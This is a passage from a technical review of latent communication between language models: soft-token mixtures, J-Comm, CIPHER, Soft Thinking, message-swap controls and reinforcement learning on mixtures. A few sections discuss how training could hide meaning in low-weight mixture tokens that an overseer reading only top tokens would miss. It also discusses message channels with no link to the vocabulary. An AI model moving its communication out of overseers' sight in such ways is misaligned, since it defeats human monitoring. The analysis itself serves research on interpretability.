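The overlap between the vocabularies of different model families varies widely. *Cool-Fusion* (2024) puts the share of tokens common to LLaMA-3 and Phi-3 at 6.4%. *XBridge* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 have 109,566 tokens in common, or 85.4% of Llama's vocabulary, but that only 32.2% of Mistral-7B's vocabulary is in Qwen2.5's.

Researchers who combine several models' predictions into one met this problem earlier. *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble* (2024) matches tokens across vocabularies and uses the matches to project each model's distribution into a common space. *Cool-Fusion* instead compares short pieces of text that all the tokenizers can produce, on the grounds that matching individual tokens introduces errors.

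Wang and colleagues use a simpler rule to send messages from Qwen3-8B to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. If a token's exact string is also in Llama's vocabulary, they use Llama's embedding for it. If not, they split the string with Llama's tokenizer and average the embeddings of the pieces. They then mix the results with the sender's weights as before, so each step of the sender still yields one vector. The J channel uses only the 109,566 tokens that the two vocabularies share.

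Averaging the pieces loses much of a word's meaning. Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025), in *Token Distillation*, give the example of "palatable", which a tokenizer may split into "pal", "at" and "able". None of the three embeddings has much to do with taste. The model works out the word's meaning in its layers as it reads the pieces in sequence, and averaging the raw embeddings skips that step. Dobler et al. gave eight models new single tokens for words that often occur in biomedical tests. The models averaged 66.5% with the original pieces, 60.8% when each new token's embedding was the mean of its pieces' embeddings, and 57.5% with random embeddings. The mean therefore kept only about a third of the original pieces' advantage over random embeddings.

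The average also loses the order of the pieces. Llama 3.1 has a single token for "199", while Qwen2.5 splits it into "1", "9", "9". If Llama were the sender, "199", "919" and "991" would all become the same vector. Wang and colleagues sent messages from Qwen to Llama, where this matters less because Qwen generates numbers one digit at a time and Llama has tokens for single digits.

Yang and colleagues keep the order by placing the pieces in successive positions. They can do this because they send tokens from a document, which has only one token at each position. In a soft token, one candidate might need three positions and another only one, with no obvious way to line them up for averaging.

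Exact matches can also cause problems. If the sender produces a word as two tokens and the receiver's vocabulary contains both, the rule passes them on unchanged, even if the receiver's tokenizer normally encodes that word as a single token. The receiver then gets a sequence that was rare in its training data.

Losing the identity of names and numbers can make a receiver's answers much worse. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a Llama sender read a document and a Qwen receiver had to answer a question about it. On a standard measure of word overlap, the receiver scored 24.6 with no message, 30.3 with only a trained connection to the sender's hidden states, 56.5 with only the document's tokens and 78.8 with both. When they changed the name of the correct answer only in the tokens, 37 of 100 answers gave the new name, compared with none when they changed it only in the hidden states.

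### J-Comm's results

The table gives J-Comm's results, in per cent, with Qwen3-8B as sender and Qwen3-4B as receiver. In the text condition, the receiver gets the sender's written plan. MedQA is a medical exam, MBPP+ a set of programming tasks, AIME a mathematics competition for high-school students, and ALFWorld a simulated household where the models choose actions.

| Test | Receiver alone | Text plan | H | H+J |
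|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.58 | 93.25 | 92.12 | 94.54 |
| MATH500 | 88.20 | 93.20 | 93.60 | 94.80 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.90 | 45.96 | 49.49 | 54.55 |
| MedQA | 69.76 | 78.55 | 78.40 | 80.52 |
| MBPP+ | 72.22 | 71.16 | 73.54 | 76.72 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 67.78 | 68.33 | 72.78 | 73.33 |
| ALFWorld | 49.25 | 61.39 | 59.70 | 62.93 |

Soft tokens alone, in the H column, beat text on four tests and lost on three. With the J channel added, the system came first on all seven. The largest gain over text was on GPQA-Diamond, where text gave 91 correct answers, H gave 98 and H+J gave 108.

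In one control, the sender took the same number of steps but fed a version of its hidden state back to itself instead of a soft token, and the message still used both channels. That system scored 43.43% on GPQA-Diamond and 89.00% on MATH500, only slightly more than the receiver alone. So the sender's method mattered, and the 400 extra vectors in the prompt don't explain the gains by themselves.

The comparison with text is less controlled. On GPQA-Diamond, the text sender had to fit its thinking and plan into 4,096 tokens, while the soft-token sender could take up to 32,768 steps. A written plan might have done better with the larger limit.

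The receiver was also limited to 8,192 tokens on GPQA-Diamond and MATH500, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. A message could therefore raise the score just by helping the receiver finish sooner. On AIME, where the limit was 31,000 tokens, H+J beat the receiver alone by 5.6 points, compared with 14.7 on GPQA-Diamond. The J channel added only 0.55 points on AIME, or a third of a question.

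The GPQA-Diamond result also looks fragile. When Wang and colleagues replaced the receiver with the larger Qwen3-8B, which should have helped, the score fell from 54.55% to 49.49%. They describe all their results as averages over three runs, but each of the 14 MATH500 and GPQA-Diamond scores in their main table equals a whole number of correct answers. An average of three runs would normally be a whole number only about a third of the time, so these scores may come from single runs.

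### Does the receiver use the J channel?

A receiver can improve without using what a message says, as Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, found when they swapped messages between questions in other systems. Wang and colleagues ran a similar check on the J channel in the transfer from Qwen to Llama. They kept the H channel for the current question but took the readouts from a different one. These are the numbers of correct answers on GPQA-Diamond, out of 198:

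| Llama alone | Text plan | H | H + matching J | H + J from another question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73 | 71 | 75 | 69 |

Llama answered six more questions correctly with matching readouts than with mismatched ones, and four more than with no readouts. This would be expected if Llama used the readouts' content, but with 198 questions, differences this small could easily be chance.

The jump from 40 to 71 with H alone is far too large for that. It shows that a soft-token message can still help about as much as text after the change of vocabulary. It is harder to tell how much of the help came from the message's content. The questions have four options, so guessing would give about 50 correct answers, and Llama alone got fewer. It must often have failed to give a valid answer in time or in the required format, and almost any message might have helped with that. Wang and colleagues could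 have settled this by testing an H channel taken from another question, but they report no such condition.

They also looked at the words in the J channel for two questions, with Qwen3-4B as the receiver. The first was a MedQA question about which protein's regulation is most affected in a patient with an abnormality of chromosome 18. The answer is caspase-9, which is involved in apoptosis, or programmed cell death. "Apoptosis" appears in neither the question nor the options, but it was among the 32 tokens at 68 of the 400 positions. Ranked by the total size of their readouts, "apoptosis" came third, "apopt" fourth and "inhibition" twelfth. In a message from an unrelated question about swollen lymph nodes, "apoptosis" appeared at only two positions.

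An overseer could have learned something about the sender's computation from this list. But the receiver also answered correctly, and explained the role of apoptosis, when it got only the H channel or readouts from the other question. The message therefore had relevant content that a person could read, but the example gives no evidence that the receiver needed it. Tokens containing "apopt" made up only 1.04% of the total size of the readouts.

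The second question is how many ways eight people can sit around a square table if rotations count as the same arrangement. The message contained "permutations", "factorial" and "rotations". With matching readouts, the receiver finished with the correct answer after 6,018 tokens. With mismatched readouts or none, it was still alternating between the correct formula and a wrong one at the 8,192-token limit. Here the J channel may have made the difference, but this is a single example, and the response length would vary between runs anyway because the receiver samples its text at random.

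### CIPHER on newer models

Wang and colleagues also tested CIPHER, and it did badly. This seems to be the first published result for CIPHER on recent reasoning models. The table gives the results, in per cent, for two Qwen3-4B models using CIPHER and for Qwen3-4B answering alone.

| Test | Qwen3-4B alone | Two Qwen3-4B with CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 88.20 | 80.40 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.90 | 35.35 |
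| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 67.78 | 58.33 |

The gap on MATH500 is 39 questions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the settings match, the receiver would have done better without the message.

The two columns come from separate experiments, whose conditions match as far as the paper describes them. The receiving model, the questions and the token limits for each test are the same, and Wang and colleagues state that they used the same receiver software and prompts for all the methods they compared with J-Comm. But they commit to matching software and limits only within each comparison, not between the two experiments.

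It also doesn't report CIPHER's settings, such as message length, number of rounds or temperatures, on which CIPHER's accuracy depends heavily. The prompts suggest that the re-test used a single message from a planner to a solver, not a debate in which both models revise their answers. So the result shows that CIPHER's messages can make a capable receiver perform worse in this setup, but it doesn't show how well a tuned CIPHER debate would work on the same models.

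Soft tokens themselves probably did not cause the drop in CIPHER's score, since the H channel also uses them and raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH500 to 93.60% with Qwen3-8B as the sender. J-Comm's adjustment for similar embeddings accounted for only 3.4 points on that test, less than half of what CIPHER lost. The remaining possible causes are the removal of the tail, the rescaling and the unknown settings, and no experiment separates their effects.

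The setup may also have been unfavourable to other methods. LatentMAS, which passes on key-value caches, scored 83.20% on MATH500 in the same comparison, also below the receiver alone. When Peng and colleagues tested LatentMAS on five other benchmarks, using Qwen3-4B and four agents, it beat the single model on all of them.

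## How much of a mixture the receiving model uses

If a receiver responds only to the top token of each soft token, it gets no more information from a message made of mixtures than it would from text. Most of the evidence comes from models that take their own mixtures as input. Training on mixtures, as in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025), may change how a model responds to them, but the language models in this section had no such training.

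### Soft Thinking's claims and scores

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought, ends it with a special end-of-thinking token and then gives its answer. In Soft Thinking, the chain of thought consists of soft tokens. Each one mixes at most 10 or 15 tokens, depending on the model, at a temperature of 0.6. Once the end-of-thinking token has the largest weight, the model switches to ordinary sampling and writes its answer in text.

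Zhang and colleagues argue that a sampled token commits the model to one line of reasoning, while a mixture keeps several alive. Their mathematical case starts from the fact that the probability of an answer is an average over all possible next tokens. They approximate it by averaging the inputs and running the network once:

Σ pᵢ P(answer | token i) ≈ P(answer | Σ pᵢEᵢ)

The two sides generally differ because the network isn't linear. Zhang and colleagues repeat the approximation at every step and don't measure the error. Others can test the approximation, though. If it holds, the model's next-token distribution after a mixture of 0.6 "tea" and 0.4 "coffee" should be a 60–40 blend of the distributions it would produce after each word separately.

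Soft Thinking raised the average accuracy of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, on four maths and science tests from 83.84% with ordinary sampling to 86.32%. Its correct solutions were also 11.6% shorter. Two other models gained 1.71 and 1.11 points. About two thirds of QwQ-32B's gain came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The model solved 25 of them with Soft Thinking and an average of 23 with ordinary sampling.

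These gains depended on a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the chain of thought once the model has been confident for a set number of steps in a row. Zhang and colleagues added it because the model sometimes fell into endless repetition, which they attribute to inputs unlike any in its training. They tried four confidence thresholds and four step counts, and report the best combination. Without Cold Stop, QwQ-32B scored 73.33% on AIME 2024 and 56.98% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, compared with 76.88% and 62.00% for ordinary sampling. They don't report a run that combines ordinary sampling with Cold Stop.

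Later tests did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran Zhang and colleagues' code with the same temperature and truncation. They don't mention Cold Stop. Over eight tests, QwQ-32B averaged 80.06% with soft tokens and 82.35% with sampled tokens. Its soft-token scores were 76.67% on AIME 2024 and 57.71% on LiveCodeBench, close to what Zhang and colleagues got without Cold Stop, so the two papers conflict less than their main claims suggest.

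Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach used a version of Cold Stop in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. In one typical setting, QwQ-32B scored 96.80% on MATH500 with soft tokens and 97.08% with ordinary ones. On AIME 2024, it scored 76.25% with soft tokens and 77.29% with ordinary ones. The soft-token chains were 7% shorter on MATH500 and 12% shorter on AIME 2024. Soft Thinking may therefore save some computation, but there is little sign that it makes a model more accurate if the model hasn't been trained to use soft tokens.

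### What happens at a typical step

A method can fail to raise scores even if the model uses the whole mixture, so Wu and colleagues also looked at single steps. They collected nearly a million steps from QwQ-32B's work on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems and compared the model's next prediction when the input was the soft token, only its top token, or only its second token.

Wu and colleagues compared the runs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. The divergence from the soft-token run was concentrated around 0 for the top-token run and was often close to the maximum for the second-token run. They conclude that language models are "single-threaded" and follow the top token alone.

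How much this proves depends on how uneven the weights were. *The Illusion of Superposition?* reports that the same model's mixture weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). If only two tokens have any weight, that corresponds to weights of about 0.956 and 0.044. The toy distribution has five times as much entropy, at 0.90 nats. For the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the average was 0.10 nats.

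With weights this uneven, a model that blended both paths perfectly would also produce the pattern Wu and colleagues found. If the two tokens lead to completely different predictions, a 0.956–0.044 blend of those predictions has a divergence of 0.02 from the first and 0.87 from the second. For a 0.6–0.4 blend, the divergences are 0.24 and 0.40. The million steps are therefore good evidence that Soft Thinking usually behaves like ordinary text, but weaker evidence that the model can't use a second token with substantial weight.

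The same problem affects the swap experiment by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues. Every 50 steps, they replaced the current soft token with its top token, left the earlier soft tokens in place and compared the model's hidden states at five layers. The average cosine similarity was 0.996 for QwQ-32B and 0.998 for Qwen2-1.5B. But a 0.956–0.044 mixture of two perpendicular embeddings of equal length has a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the first embedding, so the inputs to the two runs were already nearly the same.

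A minority of steps may also differ greatly from the averages. The paper gives the entropy as 0.18 ± 0.34, and since entropy can't be negative, a spread this large means that most steps were well below the average and a few were far above it. For example, if four steps in five had all their weight on one token and the fifth looked like the toy distribution, the mean would be 0.18 and the standard deviation 0.36. The "typical" vector of 0.956 and 0.044 might then rarely occur.

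The paper reports a cosine similarity of 0.996 ± 0.025. One comparison in forty with a cosine of 0.84, and all the rest at 1, would produce the same two numbers. The real pattern is surely less tidy, but an average of 0.996 is consistent with the soft token making a clear difference at occasional steps. The paper breaks its results down by layer and by position in the chain, and both breakdowns mix steps where the model was certain with steps where it was uncertain. The experiment also stopped each chain after 2,048 tokens, about half the average length of a full soft chain on MATH500 and a sixth of the average on AIME 2024.

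Many uncertain steps may not matter much for the reasoning. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined the steps where the swap had the largest effect on five problems and found that the model was mostly uncertain between punctuation marks or prepositions. A mixture of "(" and "{" doesn't represent two ways of solving a problem. Zhang and colleagues give a more interesting example, in which the model is calculating 43 × 34 and splits its probability between multiplying by 4 and by 30. It gives 4 the higher weight and multiplies by 4 a few steps later. They present this as exploration of several paths, but a model that followed only the top token would have done the same, and the choice affects only the order of the two multiplications.

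### Mixtures with more even weights

To see what happens when a second token has substantial weight, Wu and colleagues built mixtures by hand. They picked steps where the top two tokens led to different predictions and set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4. They then used the logit lens, which multiplies a middle layer's hidden state by the unembedding matrix, to get a provisional prediction at each layer.

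For each of the two tokens, they took the top five predictions from a run with that token alone and counted how many were among the top ten in the mixture run. Both counts rose over the first two or three layers. After that, the first token's count kept rising to five, while the second token's count fell, though not to zero, because the two tokens had some predictions in common.

This is much stronger evidence for the single-thread account than the results from the million steps. The list had room for all ten predictions, so the second token's predictions were not left off for lack of space. A 60–40 blend would have given them 40% of the probability at the last layer, and most of them should have appeared on the list. The approximation behind Soft Thinking was badly wrong at these steps.

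But the larger weight always went to the token the model preferred, so either the weight or the context could have decided the outcome. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues partly separated the two by giving equal weights to the top 3, 10 or 15 tokens. In the middle layers, the model's provisional predictions still became almost the same as those for the top token alone.

An equally weighted mixture doesn't show which of its tokens was most probable. A model reading its own mixture probably recovers this from its context, because it computed the distribution one step earlier and its cache still holds the vectors it used. In a debate, the distribution comes from another model or another prompt, so the receiver may not be able to work out which token was most probable. It might therefore depend more on the mixture's weights than a model reading its own mixtures does. None of these experiments tested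 whether it does.

When tokens are weighted equally, those below the top one evidently interfere with the computation. With equal weights on three tokens, QwQ-32B's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 97.08% to 93.97%, and its chains became 25% longer. When Zhang and colleagues gave equal weights to the top five, the model solved only 2 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. If it had used only the top token, its scores should have stayed close to those for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

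Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that training on next-token prediction causes the collapse, because it rewards a model for committing to one token. They averaged randomly chosen tokens with equal weights and fed the result to Pythia-1B, a small model with published snapshots from throughout its training. In the fully trained model, the entropy of the predictions dropped sharply in the last layers. With random network weights, the entropy stayed high, and the drop grew gradually during training. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because a model can be certain about the next word without having chosen between the words in its input. For instance, a full stop may be the most likely next token after both "She poured a cup of tea" and "She poured a cup of coffee".

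A different kind of experiment, however, suggests that a model can use both tokens in a mixture. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word in a question with a mixture of two embeddings and varied the weights. They asked Llama 3 8B "Are ★ red?" as ★ moved from "apples" to "bananas". The answer shifted smoothly from "yes" to "no", whereas a model that used only the heavier token would have switched abruptly at the midpoint.

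They found similar behaviour with cats and dogs ("Do ★ meow?") and with water and juice. They tested 50 pairs of objects with four questions per pair, moving from one object to the other in 40 steps. The answers changed most abruptly in Llama 2 and Gemma 2.

Marro and colleagues asked models for the most common colour of ★. For mixtures in the middle of the range, Llama 3 and several others answered "green". The researchers take this to mean that the models treat the mixture as a fruit of its own, between apples and bananas. A simpler possibility is that the models blend their predictions for the two words. Both fruits can be green, so if "green" is the second most likely answer for each word separately, the blend could make it at least as likely as "red" and "yellow".

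These results contradict the logit-lens experiment less than they seem to. "Apples" and "bananas" play the same role in the sentence, and many of the same words can follow both. Wu and colleagues chose tokens with different continuations, so the network may have had to favour one of them to produce a coherent next word. The question about red fruit also gives the model no reason to expect apples over bananas, whereas a chain of thought has already made one token more likely. Untrained models can therefore respond to the second token in a mixture, at least when the tokens are similar and the context is neutral. Both experiments used two tokens with large weights, so they don't show how models respond to thousands of tokens with tiny weights.

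### The greedy loop

If each soft token acts like its top token, a chain of them should resemble greedy decoding. At each step, the model makes the prediction it would have made after the top token alone. Lower-ranked tokens get some weight in each mixture, but the model never follows one of them, whereas ordinary sampling would sometimes pick one.

Wu and colleagues took the top token at each step of Soft Thinking and compared the resulting chain with a greedy chain, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Soft chains were much more similar to greedy chains than sampled chains were. The similarity decreased as the chains grew longer, so the weights on the other tokens did have some effect. A small change in the probabilities can eventually put a different token on top, after which the two chains diverge.

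The table gives average accuracy over the eight tests, in per cent. The last two columns are for versions of Soft Thinking with added randomness.

| Model | Greedy | Sampled | Soft | Soft, Dirichlet | Soft, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 82.64 | 82.35 | 80.06 | 81.39 | 83.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.57 | 78.50 | 72.13 | 78.36 | 79.55 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.85 | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.12 | 83.41 |

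Wu and colleagues attribute Soft Thinking's low scores to the greedy loop, since greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. This explanation fits the DeepSeek and Skywork models, which score six or seven points lower with greedy decoding than with sampling. It can't explain the result for QwQ-32B, which does as well with greedy decoding as with sampling but scores 2.6 points lower with soft tokens than with greedy decoding. Something else must have lowered that score, perhaps the repetition that led Zhang and colleagues to introduce Cold Stop.

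*Multiplex Thinking* (2026) makes a related criticism: Soft Thinking is deterministic, so a model can't explore different lines of reasoning by trying again. Wu and colleagues' remedy, Stochastic Soft Thinking, adds randomness to the weights before averaging the embeddings. The better of their two methods uses the Gumbel-Softmax formula:

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here each gᵢ is a new random number drawn at each step from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, and τ controls how evenly the new weights y are spread. Suppose the draws for "tea", "coffee" and "soup" are 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4. With τ = 0.5, the weights change from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.19, 0.80 and 0.01, so the model continues mostly from "coffee".

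With Gumbel noise, each token comes out on top with exactly its original probability, so "coffee" leads in three draws out of ten on average. The top token of the noisy mixture is therefore an ordinary sample, with some of the other candidates mixed in. As τ approaches zero, the other candidates disappear and the method becomes ordinary sampling. An overseer who saw "coffee 0.80" in such a message could not interpret 0.80 as the model's confidence in "coffee".

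The other method draws the new weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random weights that average to the original ones. One setting controls how far the new weights vary from the originals. Wu and colleagues had trouble finding a useful value in between, because a low value puts nearly all the weight on one token and a high value leaves the mixture almost unchanged.

Gumbel noise raised the three models' averages by 3.0, 7.4 and 4.2 points over plain Soft Thinking, but ordinary sampling produces most of that gain. Gumbel noise beat sampling by 0.7, 1.0 and 0.4 points, and the mixture itself might account for this difference. Part of the difference may instead come from the choice of τ, because Wu and colleagues chose 0.5 after trying seven values and don't describe using separate questions for tuning.

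They also gave Qwen2.5 base models of various sizes up to 32 attempts at each MATH500 problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Stochastic Soft Thinking beat sampling at every model size and number of attempts. The added tokens may therefore make the attempts more varied, but the model doesn't need to follow several lines of reasoning at once to get that benefit.

### Swapping in a message from another question

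A model that reads its own mixtures already has the context they came from. A message from another agent could contain new information. A better score might then mean that the receiver used that information or, as with J-Comm, only that the message made the receiver finish sooner.

Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, separate these effects by replacing the message. They run the same receiver, with the same question and prompt, under four conditions:

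- no message
- the sender's message about the current question
- a message of similar length that the sender produced for a different question from the same test
- a message that the receiver produced for itself, with the same amount of computation

The gain from adding a message then splits into two parts. The effect of getting any message of that kind is the difference between the wrong message and no message, and the effect of the message's content is the difference between the right message and the wrong one. The table gives their results for two sizes of Qwen3, in percentage points.

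| Test and model | Questions | Total effect | Kept by the wrong message | Due to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 4B | 60 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH500, 8B | 40 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |

On MATH500, more than half of the smaller model's 15-point gain remained when the message was swapped for one about a different problem, so less than half of the gain depended on the message's content. On GSM8K, the total effect on the same model was close to zero because a loss from receiving any message roughly cancelled a gain from the message's content.

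The samples are very small. The 15-point gain is nine questions out of 60, and content accounts for four of those nine. Both MATH500 experiments used a single run. The 95% interval for the content effect extends from 0.42 to 12.50 points for the 4B model and includes zero for the 8B model.

The receiver could also generate only 2,048 tokens, and unfinished answers counted as wrong. Chains of thought on MATH500 are often longer than that (QwQ-32B's average more than 4,000 tokens), so the wrong message may have helped by shortening the response. Zhang and Emu don't test this.

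The fourth condition gave mixed results. On GSM8K, the 4B receiver scored two points higher with its own message than with the sender's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On MATH500, the 8B receiver scored ten points higher with the sender's message than with its own, although the content effect for that model was under two points. Content can therefore help even when the receiver could have produced it alone.

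All of these experiments used LatentMAS's key-value caches, not soft tokens. Caches hold far more of the sender's state than soft tokens do, so neither the size of the content effect nor the benefit from a wrong message carries over to mixtures.

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) reports a larger audit of the same system, with 500 questions per condition and five runs. On GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, accuracy with right and wrong caches differed by at most 2.8 points for three sizes of Qwen3, including the two that Zhang and Emu used. The 5.17-point estimate of the content effect on GSM8K is therefore probably too high, unless differences in setup explain the discrepancy. The audit did not include MATH500.

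On MedQA, a wrong cache lowered the receiver's score by only 0.4 points, while a cache filled with zeros lowered it by 14.7. The larger drop probably overstates the benefit of getting a message. In another test from the same study, which had four options, zeros reduced Qwen3-8B to about 2% correct, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A blank cache therefore seems to disrupt the receiver rather than just leave it uninformed.

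The other test shows that the receiver can use a message's content, though it could mostly do without it on the standard tests. Cheng and colleagues gave the sender a list of four invented names, each with an invented code word, and asked the receiver which name went with a given code word, something it couldn't know without the message. Qwen3-8B was correct every time with the right cache, and 23 to 25% of the time with a cache from a list that didn't contain the answer. When it got the cache for a different question, it gave that question's correct answer in about 64% of cases.

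A wrong message can greatly lower the receiver's score when the receiver relies on the channel. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) used language models that repeatedly revise a whole passage instead of writing it from left to right. They left the models unchanged but trained small networks to write and read the messages, each made of four vectors with no link to the vocabulary. Two agents each got one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. The receiver scored 72.6% without messages, 80.8% with the right ones and 46.8% with messages from another question. The 8.2-point improvement is therefore a 34.0-point gain from the messages' content minus a 25.8-point loss from receiving a message at all.

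### The same test for mixtures

Zhang and Emu explain that their test can be applied to CIPHER by replacing the sequence of soft tokens with one from another question just before it enters the receiver's input. Neither they nor Pham and colleagues ran this version. The ablation by Pham and colleagues changed where the mixtures were but not which tokens went into them.

Soft tokens also allow a finer test, because a program can change part of each mixture and leave the rest. An experimenter could keep the top tokens and their weights but replace the tail with one from a message about another question, scaled to the same total weight. If the receiver did worse with the replacement, the original tail must have carried useful information about the question. Deleting the tail would be less informative, because it also changes the vector's length and how closely the vector resembles an ordinary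 embedding. Either change might affect the receiver's performance even if the receiver had not used the tail's content.

The choice of messages and questions would matter as much as the swap. At a typical Soft Thinking step, the lower-ranked tokens together have only a few per cent of the weight, so a test that averaged over all steps could easily miss an effect at the uncertain steps. CIPHER's high-temperature debaters would be better senders because they put much more weight on lower-ranked tokens. The questions should depend on facts that only the sender has, as in Cheng and colleagues' test with invented names, since a receiver that can solve the problem alone may ignore a message even if it can interpret it.

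The test would also need many more questions than Zhang and Emu used. Their interval for the content effect on MATH500 was 12 points wide with 60 questions. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, narrowing it to 3 points would take about a thousand.

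## What changes when models are trained on mixtures

Models that haven't been trained on mixtures mostly follow a soft token's top token, but training could change that. Reinforcement learning has a model attempt each question several times, scores the final answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the model reasons in soft tokens, this changes both the weights it assigns to the tokens in each mixture and how it responds to those weights.

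Suppose a model happens to put 3% on "soup" just before it checks its arithmetic, and checking improves its answers. Training might strengthen this link until 3% on "soup" reliably triggers a check, even in problems unrelated to food. The training score depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't tie the mixture weights to the words' ordinary meanings. An overseer who saw only the largest weights, such as "tea 0.6, coffee 0.3", would miss the trigger.

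This is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Training starts from a network that already uses words in the ordinary way, and the final answer is still text. Many training methods also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's predictions move away from those it made before training. To confirm the hypothesis, an experiment would have to show that a trained model depends on the mixture weights and that the words no longer explain what those weights do. The trained models in this section all read their own messages, so training adjusts sender and receiver together.

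### Adding noise to the vector

Reinforcement learning needs attempts that differ from one another, but plain soft tokens are deterministic. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* gets around this by adding noise to each soft token:

ẽ = Σ pᵢEᵢ + σn

Here n is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and σ makes the noise about a third as long as a typical token embedding. The aim is to maximize the expected reward R(a) of the final answer a. For one attempt, the loss is

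−R(a) × [log π(ẽ) + log π(a | ẽ)]

The second term in the brackets is the log-probability of the answer text, given the chain of soft tokens. The first is the log-probability of the chain itself, which is easy to calculate because the noise is normally distributed:

log π(ẽ) = −Σₜ ‖ẽₜ − eₜ‖² / 2σ² + constant

In this formula, eₜ is the mixture at step t before the noise. A correct answer earns 100 points, a wrong one in the right format earns 10, and the program subtracts the average score of the other attempts at the same question. After an above-average attempt, training therefore moves the model's mixtures towards the noisy vectors used in that attempt. The formula contains only distances between vectors, so training can make any change in the weights that moves the mixture in the right direction, including a change in the tail.

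The researchers also trained a "fuzzy" version at a temperature close to zero, where the mixture is practically the top token's embedding plus noise. The table shows Llama 3.2 3B's percentage scores on MATH500 after training on a related set of maths problems. Pass@32 is the share of questions the model solves at least once in 32 attempts.

| Training | One attempt, ordinary tokens | One attempt, soft tokens | Pass@32, ordinary tokens | Pass@32, soft tokens |
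|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 37.2 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Ordinary tokens | 49.1 | 48.1 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Fuzzy tokens | 48.5 | 45.6 | 81.5 | 79.9 |
| Soft tokens | 44.5 | 43.2 | 82.2 | 80.2 |

Even the model trained on soft tokens did slightly better with ordinary ones. The researchers found similar results across their other models and tests, and recommend training with soft tokens and deploying with ordinary ones. The results suggest that training didn't teach the model to keep indispensable information in the mixture weights, since removing them should then have hurt its performance. They don't prove that the model ignores the weights when it has them, because a model that switches to ordinary tokens can also put its reasoning into words.

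The mixtures also don't seem to explain why the training was useful, since fuzzy training, which has almost no mixing, did as well as soft training overall. Both mainly preserved what the model could already do. Ordinary training lowered pass@32 from 82.0% to 78.7%, while soft training left it at 82.2%. The difference was larger for Llama 3.1 8B, whose MATH500 score fell from 44.4% to 20.2% after ordinary training on GSM8K but was 44.7% after soft training.

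Soft training also left the uncertainty of the model's predictions close to its original level. A model that changed so little is unlikely to have developed a new code, especially since the training was short, with 4,000 steps of two questions each and chains of at most 512 tokens. The top tokens also had a small role as text during training, because the program ended a chain once they spelled out "The final answer is:".

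### Adding noise to the weights

In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) object to adding the noise to the vector. Many different sets of weights give the same vector, so when a noisy vector leads to a correct answer, it isn't clear which tokens to credit. A noisy vector also almost never equals any mixture of a few tokens. This is a problem for an overseer too, because no short list of weights then describes the model's actual input.

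Their method puts the noise on the weights instead, applying Wu and colleagues' Gumbel-Softmax formula to at most five top tokens. Each message is therefore a list of no more than five tokens. The program records the noise εᵢ that each token received, and after the attempt it pushes the token's log-probability in proportion to

A × (1 − exp(−εᵢ))

A is positive if the attempt scored above its group's average and negative if below. With the earlier toy draws of 0.1, 1.5 and 0.4 for "tea", "coffee" and "soup", the second factor is 0.10, 0.78 and 0.33. A good answer would push "coffee" up most but also affect the other two, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits only the sampled token.

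The mixtures are much closer to single tokens than this suggests. Zheng and colleagues set the Gumbel temperature τ to 0.1, which gives "coffee" 99.9% of the weight in the same draws. Even when two tokens are equally probable, the one that receives less weight gets more than 10% in only 11% of draws. That share rises to half at τ = 0.5, the setting Wu and colleagues chose for models not trained on mixtures.

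When Zheng and colleagues loosened these limits, either by raising τ to 0.25 or by removing top-p truncation, training collapsed and the model's predictions moved far from the original model's. They attribute this to soft tokens that the model could not interpret. Their successful recipe keeps both limits and includes a small KL penalty, so it leaves little room for a code spread over many mixture weights.

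The table shows average percentage accuracy on five maths tests. The ordinary-token baseline is GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares attempts within a group.

| Model | Measure | Untrained, ordinary tokens | GRPO, ordinary tokens | SofT-GRPO, soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | One attempt | 58.09 | 61.28 | 61.39 |
| | Pass@32 | 83.23 | 82.39 | 85.18 |
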